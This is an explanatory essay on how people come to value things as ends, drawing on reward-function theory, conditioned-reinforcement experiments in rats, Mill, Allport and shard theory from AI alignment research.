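# How people come to value things for their own sake, and whether imitation can create such values

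## What does it mean to value something for its own sake?

To value something for its own sake is to want it even when it leads to nothing else one wants. Philosophers and psychologists call such a thing an end, or a terminal value. They contrast it with a means, or instrumental value, which a person wants only because it leads to something else. A bus ticket is a means for nearly everyone, and freedom from pain is an end. Newborn babies want little beyond milk, warmth, company and relief from pain. Adults care about chess, honesty, a religion or a particular way of dressing, and many seem to have learned to value these things as ends.

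There are three main explanations of how people come to value something for its own sake. Something neutral may gain value because reward keeps accompanying it. People may come to value something because others approve of it. Or a person may adopt the ends of someone they watch. Comparing these explanations requires some idea of what an end is and how an observer could recognise one, which is harder to work out than it seems.

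### Means, ends and the reward function

In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) defines ends using a decision tree, a map of the actions open to a person and what each would lead to. The tree consists of a set of beliefs, each of the form "in situation x, action a leads to situation y with probability p", and a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself.

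In Rigoli's example, someone in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The fridge scores 0 on its own and the chocolate scores 10. Opening the fridge is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and all 9 points come from the chocolate. An end is any outcome whose own score isn't zero. A negative score marks something to avoid for its own sake, such as pain. An outcome that scores zero can still matter a great deal, but only because of what it leads to.

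People can value the same activity both for its own sake and as a means to something else. Rigoli mentions a person who runs because running is enjoyable and also because it is healthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running scores 3 in itself and brings a one-in-two chance of good health, which scores 10. A run is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. If the runner came to believe that running does nothing for health, the total would fall only to 3. So asking how much someone would still want a thing without its consequences is often more useful than asking whether it is a means or an end.

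Rigoli avoids the word "goal" for this purpose. Someone who follows the instructions in a psychology experiment has a goal, but may not care about the task. The participant may want to feel capable, escape boredom, impress the experimenter or just do as told.

An end can also begin as a means. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) illustrates this with an imagined Alexander the Great, who compares conquest, philosophy and luxury. He considers how well each would bring basic satisfactions, such as admiration, on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square. Conquest wins with an invented probability of 0.7, against 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury. He then pursues conquest everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking would satisfy him more, and he eats to be fit for battle. The theory is a proposal about how minds work rather than a finding, but it distinguishes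 why a person came to want something from what they want it for now.

An observer usually can't answer the second question from a person's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that learns what its user, Alice, likes by watching what she picks. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may hate vegetables but eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

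Marklund and colleagues model a person who chooses between short stretches of behaviour according to the reward collected on the way plus the value of the situation at the end, where "value" means all the reward still to come. They then suppose an observer who overlooks this future reward and takes each choice as a sign of immediate reward. If the choices compare single steps from a shared starting point, and enough such comparisons link all the situations together, then even with unlimited data the observer's estimate of the reward function is the value function plus a constant. The observer therefore mistakes the reward that a means leads to for reward from the means itself. A child who watches an older child to work out what he wants faces a similar problem.

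### Three uses of "intrinsic"

Writers on this subject use "intrinsic" to mean at least three different things. Philosophers usually mean an end in the sense above, something a person wants without deriving that desire from another.

Psychologists usually use "intrinsic motivation" to mean that a person finds an activity interesting or enjoyable. *Study suggests skateboarders offer a valuable life lesson for us all*, a San Francisco State University news item, reports research by Boyd that used the term for behaviour people engage in "because it's personally rewarding". Boyd got the idea from a boy who kept failing at a skateboard trick, had worked on it for more than a year and meant to carry on. The boy may not have enjoyed all those failed attempts, and he may want to land the trick far more than he likes trying. People can strongly want something they don't much like. Rigoli cites a theory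 of addiction according to which people in an advanced stage crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. Rigoli's reward function concerns wanting rather than liking.

People also hold some standards as their own. Someone who tells the truth when a lie would be safe and profitable may not enjoy doing so. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms with which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish others who break them. Psychologists use "internalisation" to mean the change from obeying a rule under pressure to following it as one's own. But an internalised standard need not be valued for its own sake either. A person can fully accept that they ought to floss every night and still stop if dentists declare it useless.

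Because these uses overlap in real people, it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for another. A questionnaire about how much children enjoy drawing gives little evidence of whether they would still think drawing worth doing if they stopped enjoying it, and no evidence of whether they would think less of a friend who gave it up.

### What people want from the start

Learning needs a starting point, and innate drives provide one. These are the wants and aversions that evolution gave us. The least controversial are the bodily drives for food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Practically everyone has them, though their strength varies from person to person and with the state of the body. Experience can also change them a great deal, but Rigoli calls them innate because experience is unlikely to erase them.

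The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed a longer list in the 1940s, a hierarchy that runs from bodily needs and safety up through love, self-esteem, curiosity and beauty to the fulfilment of one's talents. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later proposed another, made up of competence, autonomy and closeness to others. Rigoli reads the evidence more cautiously, as supporting at least two kinds of drive beyond the bodily ones.

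The evidence for social drives comes from very young children. In every culture researchers have studied, they help others without prompting and seek out bonding, shared attention and joint activity with adults. Because this behavior appears early and universally, an innate drive is likely but not certain. Adults feed and comfort babies from the first day, so part of a small child's pleasure in company could be learned.

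Young children also seek out new and surprising things even when they gain nothing else from them, which suggests that curiosity is innate. Rigoli doubts this because a new toy attracts a child only until it becomes familiar, so biology can't have fixed the value of that toy. Perhaps, then, curiosity belongs with the learned ends. The argument seems to support this only in part. Experience determines which toys count as new, but the rule that new things are worth exploring could still be innate, much as hunger is innate although children have to learn what foods there are.

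No plausible list of innate drives includes skateboarding or keeping meat separate from milk. If people value these things for their own sake, they have learned to value them that way.

### Could values also lie in how a person divides up the options?

The account so far places a person's ends only in the numbers in the reward function. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this is incomplete. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became a sincere atheist. Masha no longer believes that the dietary laws matter, but she still counts days from sunset, and when she plans lunch she asks herself "meat or dairy?" where someone else might ask "spicy or not?". The question she starts from affects what she eats. Aronowitz calls such a division of the world into options and outcomes a state space. She concludes that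 Masha still values parts of her old religious life because they remain in her state space.

One could reply that the division only reflects values and isn't part of them. Aronowitz agrees that this holds for some simple artificial agents. Take a machine that has to get out of hedge mazes quickly. Its designer fixes the reward first and then picks the simplified picture of the maze that serves it best, using the formula

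VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where VOR is the value of a representation c, U(π_c) is how well the machine can expect to do with a plan based on c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. A machine that walks the maze needs little more than a floor plan. One that trims the hedges needs their height. In both cases the picture follows from the reward and adds nothing to it.

Aronowitz argues that people instead take their divisions from their language, their culture and their own past. She cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when something changed direction, while German speakers did not mark these changes. This difference matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Rebuilding every division whenever one's values change would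 also take a lot of computation, so it makes sense for people to keep old ones.

The experiment is good evidence that culture affects how people divide up events, but not that these divisions are values. Aronowitz says she found no study of past values surviving in the way people now divide events. A sceptic can still describe Masha as a wholehearted atheist with some old habits of attention.

Aronowitz's description gives such a person more ways to become consistent. Her character Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. On the usual view, he has the right values but divides up his options badly. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent, and he could resolve this by changing how he divides up his options, changing his values, or doing some of each. Zaid,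 by contrast, doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with a brother who does, and he slips into dividing things up the way his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure that readers will share the intuition. Her argument covers only thinkers with limited capacity. In at least one theory of ideal choice, Richard Jeffrey's, the way a person divides up the options makes no difference to what they should do.

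Even someone who rejects the theory can accept Zaid's idea that a person may learn how somebody else categorizes things before coming to want anything that other person wants.

### A 13-year-old takes up skateboarding

A 13-year-old boy spends an afternoon at a skate park watching a 17-year-old he admires. A week later he has a second-hand board and rides it every day, which could be explained in several ways.

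- Automatic copying: people fall into the posture and movements of whoever they are with, and on one theory that Rigoli discusses this happens through direct links between seeing and doing, with no aim involved. That might explain the boy's new slouch. It is hard to see how it could explain saving up for a board.
- A means to approval: he wants the older boy to like him, or he wants to belong with the skaters. Rigoli's parallel is a child who joins in a friend's new game to bond with the friend and has no interest in the game.
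- A belief that skating is fun or useful: he saw the older boy laughing, and saw how fast he got home. He has learned a fact about what skating leads to. His beliefs have changed and his reward function hasn't.
- A liking trained by reward: once he starts there is speed, praise and company, and after enough of these skating attracts him by itself. Psychologists call the process conditioned reinforcement.
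- A new end taken from the model: he infers that the older boy is after skating as such, and comes to want it too, without any reward having accompanied it. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning.

Several of these can be true at once, or one after another. A boy who starts skating for approval may like it for its own sake by the summer. He may also, like Zaid, start to notice kerbs and handrails as things to ride before he much cares about riding them. Rigoli discusses a similar boy, John, who wants to play basketball, and thinks it is probably impossible in everyday life to be sure where such an end came from. An experimenter who controls what people see and receive has a better chance of finding out.

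### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The table gives what each explanation predicts if it is the whole truth about the boy.

| Explanation | The original payoff goes | Nobody is watching | Months pass | He moves to a town without skaters | The payoff comes another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic copying | No effect | Stops if the model has gone too | Stops | Stops | No effect |
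| Means to approval | Stops | Stops, unless he is practising for later | Lasts as long as the approval | Stops, unless it impresses people there | Stops |
| Belief that it is fun or useful | Stops once he notices | Continues | Lasts as long as the belief | Continues if it still pays | Stops |
| Trained liking | Continues, at least for a while | Continues | May fade and come back | Continues | Continues |
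| New end from the model | Continues | Continues | Unknown | Continues | Continues |

The classic way to test whether someone values an activity for its own sake is to take away the original reward, which psychologists call a devaluation test. Suppose the 17-year-old gives up skating and calls it childish. If the boy stops too, he was probably after approval. If he carries on, skating may have become an end for him, but he may also have found another reward, such as the respect of the other skaters, or not yet have realized that skating no longer wins approval. Rigoli describes an experiment by Balleine (1992) in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed some of them until they were full and tested them with the lever again, with no food coming out. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats could find out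 what it was worth to them on a full stomach, and they gave up after a few trials. So persistence is weak evidence of valuing an activity for its own sake unless the learner has had a chance to find out that the original reward is now worthless.

Habit is a further complication, because animals and people often continue a well-practised action after its result has lost its value. A better test is whether they will take a new action to get the result, such as whether the boy takes on a paper round to pay for new wheels. Rigoli sketches a similar test for a copied end, in which an animal watches a model press a lever to make a visual cue appear and later gets a chain to pull that produces the same cue.

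Solitary behaviour is weaker evidence for a new end than it first appears. If the boy skates alone in a car park at dawn, he isn't performing for anyone there, but he may still be practising for Saturday. People can also imagine an audience. If it feels good to picture the older boy being impressed, the boy can get that reward when no one is watching.

A delay of a few days rules out automatic copying, which needs the model to be present. Over longer delays, however, skating also brings praise, friends and thrills, so a boy who started with a copied end will soon have a trained liking as well. His quitting would also be hard to interpret, because he might still value skating. When an animal has learned that a signal predicts food and the food then stops coming, its response to the signal dies out, but the response can return after some time or in a different place. Rigoli suspects that learned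 ends behave in the same way, but stresses that nobody has studied this systematically.

If the skateboarder moves to another town, he leaves behind the person he imitated, his old audience and his familiar surroundings. If he keeps skateboarding there, that suggests he values it for its own sake. But he may continue because it gets him noticed as a newcomer, or stop because he can't find smooth pavement.

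The remaining test is to supply the suspected payoff another way and see whether the person still pursues the original activity, as healthier ice cream would do for Alice's assistant. Suppose the older boy invites the younger one to join his band. If the younger boy then stops skating, he was skating for the older boy's company. If he continues, at least some of skating's appeal comes from something else. The test depends on identifying the payoff correctly, and approval is a hard case because there is no obvious point at which a person has had enough of it, as there is with food. The boy may still want the skaters' approval even if he has the band's.

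These tests do little to separate a trained liking from an end adopted from the model, and the bottom two rows of the table are nearly the same, because the two explanations differ only in how the boy came to want what he wants now. Only control over his history can separate them. To show that copying is enough, an experimenter needs something that has never come with a reward for the learner; showing that reward is enough requires a learner with nobody to copy, such as a rat alone in a box with a light and a supply of sugar water.

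## How can repeated reward turn a means into an end?

Philosophers proposed that association can turn a means into an end long before anyone ran such experiments on rats. John Gay, an English clergyman, published an essay on virtue in 1731. J. B. Schneewind's introduction to the essay explains that Gay thought people do everything they choose to do for some benefit to themselves, but that virtue requires acting for the good of others. So Gay had to explain how people who start out self-interested could come to have unselfish motives. According to *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* (Lustila, 2018), he argued that people connect the idea of their own happiness with the idea of other people's, and that benevolent motives grow out of this connection. David Hartley, a physician who credited Gay with the idea, published a theory of the mind based on association in 1749.

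In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill uses money as an example of a means that becomes an end. People at first value money only for what it will buy, but many come to want it for itself. Mill observed that a person's desire to own money can even grow as their desire for the things it buys fades. He thought that people likewise begin by valuing virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and that some come to value it without any thought of these benefits. Mill held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so someone who loves virtue for itself looks like a counterexample. He answered that virtue has become part of that person's happiness.

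Mill's observation about money is an informal devaluation test, since people still want money after the things it buys have lost their appeal. The test isn't strict, because an old man who no longer wants to travel or eat well may still want money to feel safe, or for the deference people show the rich.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport extended the idea to almost everything adults care about. He objected to theories that traced every adult interest back to a few shared drives, such as one that derived a collector's love of bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, much as a tree no longer lives off its seed. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," he wrote. For example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich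 banker and still longs for the sea. A workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, although careful work now loses him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour, and the subject absorbs him for life.

In each of these cases the original motive has probably gone, but another may have replaced it. The banker may miss the company and excitement of a ship, and the workman may want to respect himself. The examples also don't explain why some means become ends while others, such as bus tickets, don't, even after decades of use.

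Allport's animal evidence has a different weakness. He cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and kept performing it after eating their fill. Balleine's rats did the same until they had a chance to learn that food was no use to them when they were full. Allport also cites an experiment by Olson, who irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky solution. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making far more cleaning movements than untreated rats, although their ears had healed. This shows that an action can outlast its cause, but not that the rats wanted anything. A person with a tic doesn't want to twitch either, yet Allport lists tics and stammering alongside the love of the sea.

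### How a light becomes worth working for

Later experiments separate wanting from habit by making the animal learn a new action. An experimenter repeatedly switches on a light and then gives a rat food. The rat starts to react to the light much as it does to food, by salivating or going to the food cup. The experimenter then puts in a lever that switches on the light but never brings food. The rat has never pressed a lever before, yet it presses this one again and again. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, something once neutral that an animal will now work for.

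Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known formula for the first stage, in which the light gains value, in 1972:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V(t) is the value of the light on trial t, R(t) is the value of the reward that follows it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the rat got and what the light led it to expect.

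Suppose the food is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.2 and the light starts at 0. After the first pairing the light is worth 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. After the second it is worth 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6, and after the next three it is worth 4.88, 5.90 and 6.72. The steps get smaller because the food is less and less of a surprise. If the food now stops coming, R is 0 and the light loses a fifth of its value each time it appears, falling to 5.38, 4.30, 3.44, 2.75 and 2.20. Psychologists call this extinction. If the food comes only half the time, the value eventually fluctuates around 5.

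The formula keeps a single number for the light and no record of what the reward was. This number is a cached value, an estimate of how good something is that the animal builds up from past reward and uses without working out the consequences again. Suppose the food was sugar water and the rat now finds sugar water disgusting. The light's cached value stays at 6.72 until the rat sees the light and then gets the sugar water. A rat that relies on the cached value should therefore keep working for the light, while a rat that works for the light because it makes it think of sugar water should stop.

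Temporal-difference learning, a later method that computer scientists also use, extends the idea to chains of events. The learner compares the value of each event with the value of the next one, without waiting for the final reward. Suppose a tone comes before the light and the light before the food. On the first run, the food raises the light's value to 2, but the tone gains nothing because the light was still worthless when it followed the tone. On the second run, the tone comes before a light worth 2, so its value rises to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. On the third, it comes before a light worth 3.6 and rises to 1.04. Value moves back along the chain one link at a time, so the tone can become attractive even though food never comes straight after it. Most versions also reduce the value a little at each link, so an early signal is worth less than a late one.

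### What rats do when the food goes bad

Rigoli treats *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) as the main proof that learned ends exist. In this experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just eaten or drunk. Finally, the rats got a lever that switched on the cue. They pressed it, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only for the sugar water.

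*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports the same result with flavoured sugar pellets. Over two to three weeks, 11 hungry rats learned that a 30-second light or sound came before three pellets. One group then ate the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and was injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other group had the same injections but ate the pellets on different days, so that they didn't connect the two. After two or three sessions, the first group refused the pellets. The experimenters then replaced the food cup in the test box with a lever and a chain. One switched on the pellet cue for a second, and the other switched on a control cue that the rats had no reason to connect with food. Both groups worked more for the pellet cue than for the control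 cue (p = 0.043), and the rats that refused the pellets did not work detectably less than the others.

With only eleven rats, a comparison could easily miss a moderate drop. But Burke and colleagues saw the same pattern in 12 other rats with intact brains, the comparison group in a study of brain damage. These rats' preference for the cue grew over three days of testing, although no food came. Another 12 rats, with damage to the basolateral amygdala, had learned equally well to expect food after the cue, but showed no preference for the cue when they had to work for it.

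The rats fell ill in their home cages and took the test somewhere else, but other experiments suggest that rats remember in the test box that a food has gone bad. This counts against the possibility that they thought the pellets there were still good. In another experiment by Burke and colleagues, five rats learned that one light came before, for example, banana pellets and another before grape pellets, which they liked equally well. The experimenters then added a sound to the grape light and gave banana pellets after it. The rats could learn from the sound which flavour was coming, but because the new flavour was no better, they had little reason to attach any new value to the sound itself. They still worked for it, apparently because it reminded them of banana pellets. In related work from the same laboratory, rats stopped working for a sound of this kind altogether once the experimenters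 had spoiled the flavour.

So a rat can work for a cue either because the cue makes it think of a food it wants, which makes the cue a means, or because the cue has value of its own. Rigoli also describes an experiment, published in 2008 by Kathryn Burke and others, on rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. The damage affected whether the rats worked for a cue that reminded them of a food, but not whether they worked for a cue that had value of its own.

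On Rigoli's account, an ordinary food cue has both kinds of value. If the two were added together, rats should work harder for an ordinary cue than for the banana sound, and they should work less for the ordinary cue after the food has gone bad. Burke and colleagues found neither difference, but their groups were probably too small to rule either out.

### Values at second hand

A light that has become attractive because it came before food might in turn make something else attractive. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla (1980) in which animals first learned that a light came before food. They then learned that a tone came before the light, this time without food. After the experimenter devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the tone had become fully independent of the food, while the light was still partly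 a means to it.

This is the most suggestive result for Mill's kind of case, because it implies that the further a thing is from the original reward, the less it matters whether anyone still wants that reward. But the animals were only reacting to the tone as if food were coming, not working to hear it. The difference matters because the animals in Rescorla's experiment stopped reacting to the light when the food lost its value, whereas Parkinson's rats kept working for their cue. Nobody has yet tested whether animals will still work for the tone after the food has lost its value.

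There is some evidence that rats will work to hear a sound that has been followed by a signal for food, while the food is still good. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, taught two groups of rats the same things in a different order. The 22 rats in the first group heard sound A followed by sound B 12 times, with no food, and only then learned that B came before sugar pellets. When they heard A again they went to look for food, so they had evidently connected A with the pellets, but they would not press a lever to hear it. The 15 rats in the second group learned that B came before pellets first, so B was already valuable when they heard A before it. They pressed for A about as much as for B.

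If this is right, knowing that a cue leads to food isn't always enough to make a rat work for it. The cue must also have come before something that was valuable at the time, as the account of cached value predicts. The reviewers of *Preconditioned cues have no value* questioned whether working for a cue is a good test of cached value, and asked why a cue that merely predicts food shouldn't be worth some work too, as the banana sound was. One reviewer also objected to comparisons that pool A with B, because a strong effect of B can then be mistaken for an effect of A. The result for the 15 rats still rests on a pooled comparison.

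Pairing can also teach people and animals to avoid things. Rats avoid pressing a lever that switches on a signal for electric shock, and people in a gambling task avoided options that came with a picture they had learned to connect with something unpleasant. Animals also prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming, and pigeons seem to avoid a signal that no food is coming. Rigoli suggests that one principle may cover all of these cases, which is that a signal becomes attractive if it meant things were going better than expected and unattractive if it meant they were going worse. The evidence is weaker for signals that something is not coming, because nobody has shown that animals want the safety signal for its own sake rather than for the safety.

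### An end or an outdated estimate?

These experiments show that a rat can want a light without wanting what the light used to bring. A sceptic may still deny that the light is an end, because the 6.72 in the example is a record of past sugar water and remains only because nothing has yet corrected it. In the same way, someone who collects a shop's coupons because they haven't heard that the shop has closed doesn't value the coupons for their own sake.

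Rigoli considers a related objection, that cached values by definition cannot belong to the reward function, and finds it too strict. If people can learn new ends at all, experience must be able to attach value to a thing itself, and he thinks a cached value is value attached in this way. The light counts in its own right when the rat chooses what to do. In effect, the rat's brain records the reward that the light leads to as if it came from the light itself, which is what the AI assistant's designers had to worry about in Alice's case. Rigoli thinks this may be a useful shortcut, because it saves the brain from working out every consequence each time.

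He seems to be right about how the rat chooses. But the coupon collector's coupons also count in their own right until he hears about the shop. He then stops collecting, whereas a miser goes on hoarding money he knows he'll never spend.

Experimenters have no good way to put the rat in the miser's position, because they can't tell it that sugar water is no longer worth having. They can let it find out by giving it the spoiled sugar water after the light. But this also teaches the rat that the light comes before something disgusting, which could make it dislike the light even if it had valued the light as an end. If the rat then lost interest in the light, experimenters couldn't tell whether it had corrected an outdated estimate or learned a new dislike. The problem is smaller with people, because experimenters can explain the situation to them and see whether they still care.

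We also don't know how general the rats' persistence is. Animals trained to press a lever for food itself tend to stop once the food loses its value if their training was short, but keep pressing if it was long. Rigoli thinks working for a cue may follow the same pattern, but nobody has tested this.

Not all of the brain's responses to a cue behave like cached values, either. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* reports that after rats had eaten as much as they liked for half an hour, a food signal triggered less release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The drop was immediate, before the rats could learn that the signal now led to food they didn't need. A cached value should not have changed yet. The recordings don't show whether the rats would have worked for the signal, so they don't contradict Parkinson and colleagues, but they do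 make it harder to treat dopamine as a direct measure of cached value.

### Wants that fade and come back

Conditioned reinforcers fade when the reward stops. Rats gradually stop working for a light that keeps coming on without food, as the formula predicts. Allport had already conceded that a dog stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes follows. He replied that some human associations need no such support, since a single accident or bereavement can leave a person with a lifelong phobia. But his example is a fear, which may persist because people with phobias usually avoid the experiences that might cure them. Avoidance can't preserve a love of the sea in a sailor who keeps going back.

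A want that fades may still have been an end in itself, since people can tire of chess after ten years of loving it. It is harder to explain why so many human ends last for decades when a rat's interest in a light does not. They may last because they still bring a reward now and then. By the formula, a light that comes before food only one time in five keeps a value of about 2. A chess player wins some games and a careful workman gets an occasional compliment, and perhaps this is enough. If so, these ends depend more on reward than Allport believed, even if the person isn't after any particular reward.

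Rigoli offers another possibility, that a faded want is still there, much as an animal's faded reaction to a signal can return in a different place or after some time. Psychologists usually call the return in a new place renewal, and some explain the return after a delay by treating a later time as a new setting. Such returns may be why old fears are so hard to get rid of. The Rescorla-Wagner formula cannot explain them, because in the formula a light whose value has dropped to nearly 0 is almost the same as a light that never meant anything, whichever chamber the animal is in. The animal must have kept something that the formula leaves out, such as a memory that the light meant food in one place and not in another.

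It is still an open question whether rats would start working again, in a new box, for a light whose effect had faded. Even if they did, they might only have begun to expect food again. To show that the light had become an end again, an experimenter would also have to devalue the food.

Rigoli also cites research showing that people acquire most of their ethical values before adulthood and then largely keep them. This fits the idea that learned ends can last. But most adults still live among people who share their values and approve of them for holding those values, so the research doesn't show whether the values would last without any reward.

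### From a light to generosity

A rat can come to like a light that an experimenter switches on for 30 seconds before delivering food. The boy at the skate park could come to like the sight of his board or the sound of its wheels in much the same way. But many of the things people care about most, such as generosity, honesty or respect for tradition, are not sights or sounds, so nobody can switch them on before a reward. Each of these values covers an open-ended range of acts, including some that the person has never seen or done.

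In 1953 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed that a thing becomes especially attractive if it has come with several kinds of reward. His examples were money, high marks at school and phrases such as "This is very good". Money has come with food, warmth and company, so a person nearly always has some reason to want it. Experiments have given the idea only modest support. Rigoli has suggested instead that a thing's attraction depends on the number of settings in which it brings reward, even if the reward is always the same. Money should then matter more to someone who has used it in many markets than to someone who has used it in one. He has some circumstantial evidence for this but no systematic test.

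Neither proposal explains how people come to value something abstract, because money and marks are still things a person can see. Rigoli attributes this last step to generalisation. He imagines someone who has won approval for going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and has come to value each of these for itself. The person's brain identifies what they have in common, which is "respecting tradition". The person then pursues tradition itself, even in situations where they have never been rewarded for it.

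Rigoli's earlier theory, illustrated with Alexander the Great, describes such a search in more detail. It has three levels. The bottom level contains satisfactions that need no learning, such as food and admiration. The middle level contains things that bring these satisfactions in a particular setting, such as charging the enemy on the battlefield or parading in the public square. The top level contains general rules for what to do in every setting. In the example, the rule of conquest gives Alexander a 0.9 chance of satisfaction on the battlefield and in the public square, and 0.4 in the palace. The rule of luxury gives him 0.2 on the battlefield, 0.3 in the public square and 0.6 in the palace, so conquest is the better rule overall.

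The theory explains how a person could find a rule that works well in many settings, but it is less clear why the rule should then become an end. Alexander could sensibly follow the rule of conquest as a policy, remember its purpose and drop it if it stopped serving that purpose. Rigoli says that once a rule has been selected over others, the person pursues it for itself, and he supports this by pointing to how food can make a token valuable. But a token gains its value from repeated pairing with food, whereas Alexander's rule is selected by comparison with other rules. The experiments with rats don't show that this kind of selection has the same effect.

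The same rewards can also teach different rules. Attending services, wearing traditional clothes and being obedient all show respect for tradition, but they also please the person's parents. If the brain learns the rule "please my parents", the person ends up wanting approval rather than valuing tradition. Both rules fit everything that has been rewarded so far, and they prescribe different actions only in new cases, such as a tradition that the parents dislike.

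Rigoli calls his account of abstract values speculative. A test of it would have to include acts other than the ones originally rewarded. An experimenter could praise children for sharing toys and food, wait until they no longer cared about the experimenter's praise, and then see whether they made an effort to be generous in ways nobody had praised.

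## Does a person shaped by reward want the reward or the thing rewarded?

A child whose generosity began with praise may grow up wanting to help people, wanting to be praised, or wanting the pleasant feeling that praise brings. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued for years about which of these desires reward tends to produce. They train machines with rewards and look to people for clues about what goals the machines will end up with. Most of the argument has been in essays and forum comments, and relies more on thought experiments than on data.

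Researchers in this debate usually use "reward" to mean a signal in the brain, not the chocolate or applause that triggers it. The signal makes whatever the person was just doing or thinking more likely to happen again. Computer scientists call this kind of learning reinforcement learning. The researchers mostly accept that such signals shape people to some degree, but they disagree about whether people come to want the signal, the things that trigger it, or something else.

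### What shard theory claims

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued that people mostly come to want the things they were thinking about when the reward signal arrived. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which sets off the signal. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person feels a pull towards friends in similar situations. Pope and Turner call this pull a shard, and think a person's values consist of many shards, each active only in some situations.

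Turner's example is pizza after work. The taste sets off the reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, about friends, the shop round the corner and the slice on the plate. It would strengthen a desire for the signal itself only if the person had been thinking something like "this will activate my reward circuitry". People rarely think that while eating, so the person ends up caring about friends and pizza.

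Turner argued that a learner need not end up pursuing the reward signal, even though the signal is present on all these occasions, because other things accompany reward just as reliably. If a machine gets a reward only when it reaches the only red object around, its training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. He also pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't make that their overriding aim.

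These replies show that reward need not produce a reward-seeker. They don't show which of the things that accompany reward a person will come to care about. The same gap made it hard to tell a love of tradition from a wish to please one's parents. According to shard theory, the answer depends on "credit assignment", the process by which the brain works out which thoughts led to the reward. People seem to get better at this as they grow older, and Turner has admitted he doesn't know how.

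He also conceded that people care about their own experience to some extent. He guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Perhaps the answer varies, and people want the feeling in the case of pizza but the friend in the case of friendship.

Turner thinks the theory makes testable predictions. People have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, and the theory implies that a chihuahua in the room wouldn't make them more obedient, because deferring to authoritative men has been rewarded in the past and deferring around small dogs hasn't. This seems right, but ordinary conditioning predicts it too. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience and also found that it resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down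 influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who decides that honesty matters can immediately apply that decision to both a tax return and a marriage, although the two have little in common.

The theory also uses "value" very broadly. Turner includes his own reluctance to take COVID tests among his values, though it began when a positive result left him isolating alone. Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain's reward system might inform the design of safe AI, would call this an aversion. The distinction matters because the reluctance is plainly about the isolation. An account of how people acquire attractions and aversions doesn't yet explain how they come to value some things for their own sake.

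### Can genes point at honesty?

Turner argued in 2022 that genes can't directly make the brain produce reward at the thought of honesty or family, which would let people care about them without learning to. People learn most of their concepts, so the brain cells that represent "death" or "cheating" probably differ from person to person. Genes lay down the brain's basic wiring before this learning happens, so they can't wire a reward to a concept whose location is unknown in advance. An engineer who wants a machine to care about trees has a similar problem, because they can't say beforehand which part of its network will represent trees.

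Genes can use the senses, though, because the nerve cells behind the eye are in a predictable place. Turner accepts that there could be an innate detector for cute faces. But he does not think the concept of a person always ends up in roughly the same part of the brain, where an innate circuit could find it, since people blind from birth have very differently organised brains and still care about others.

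The number of things adults want also suggests that people learn most of their wants. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, one writer guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. But these figures don't settle which concepts genes can specify, since a short program can have very wide effects.

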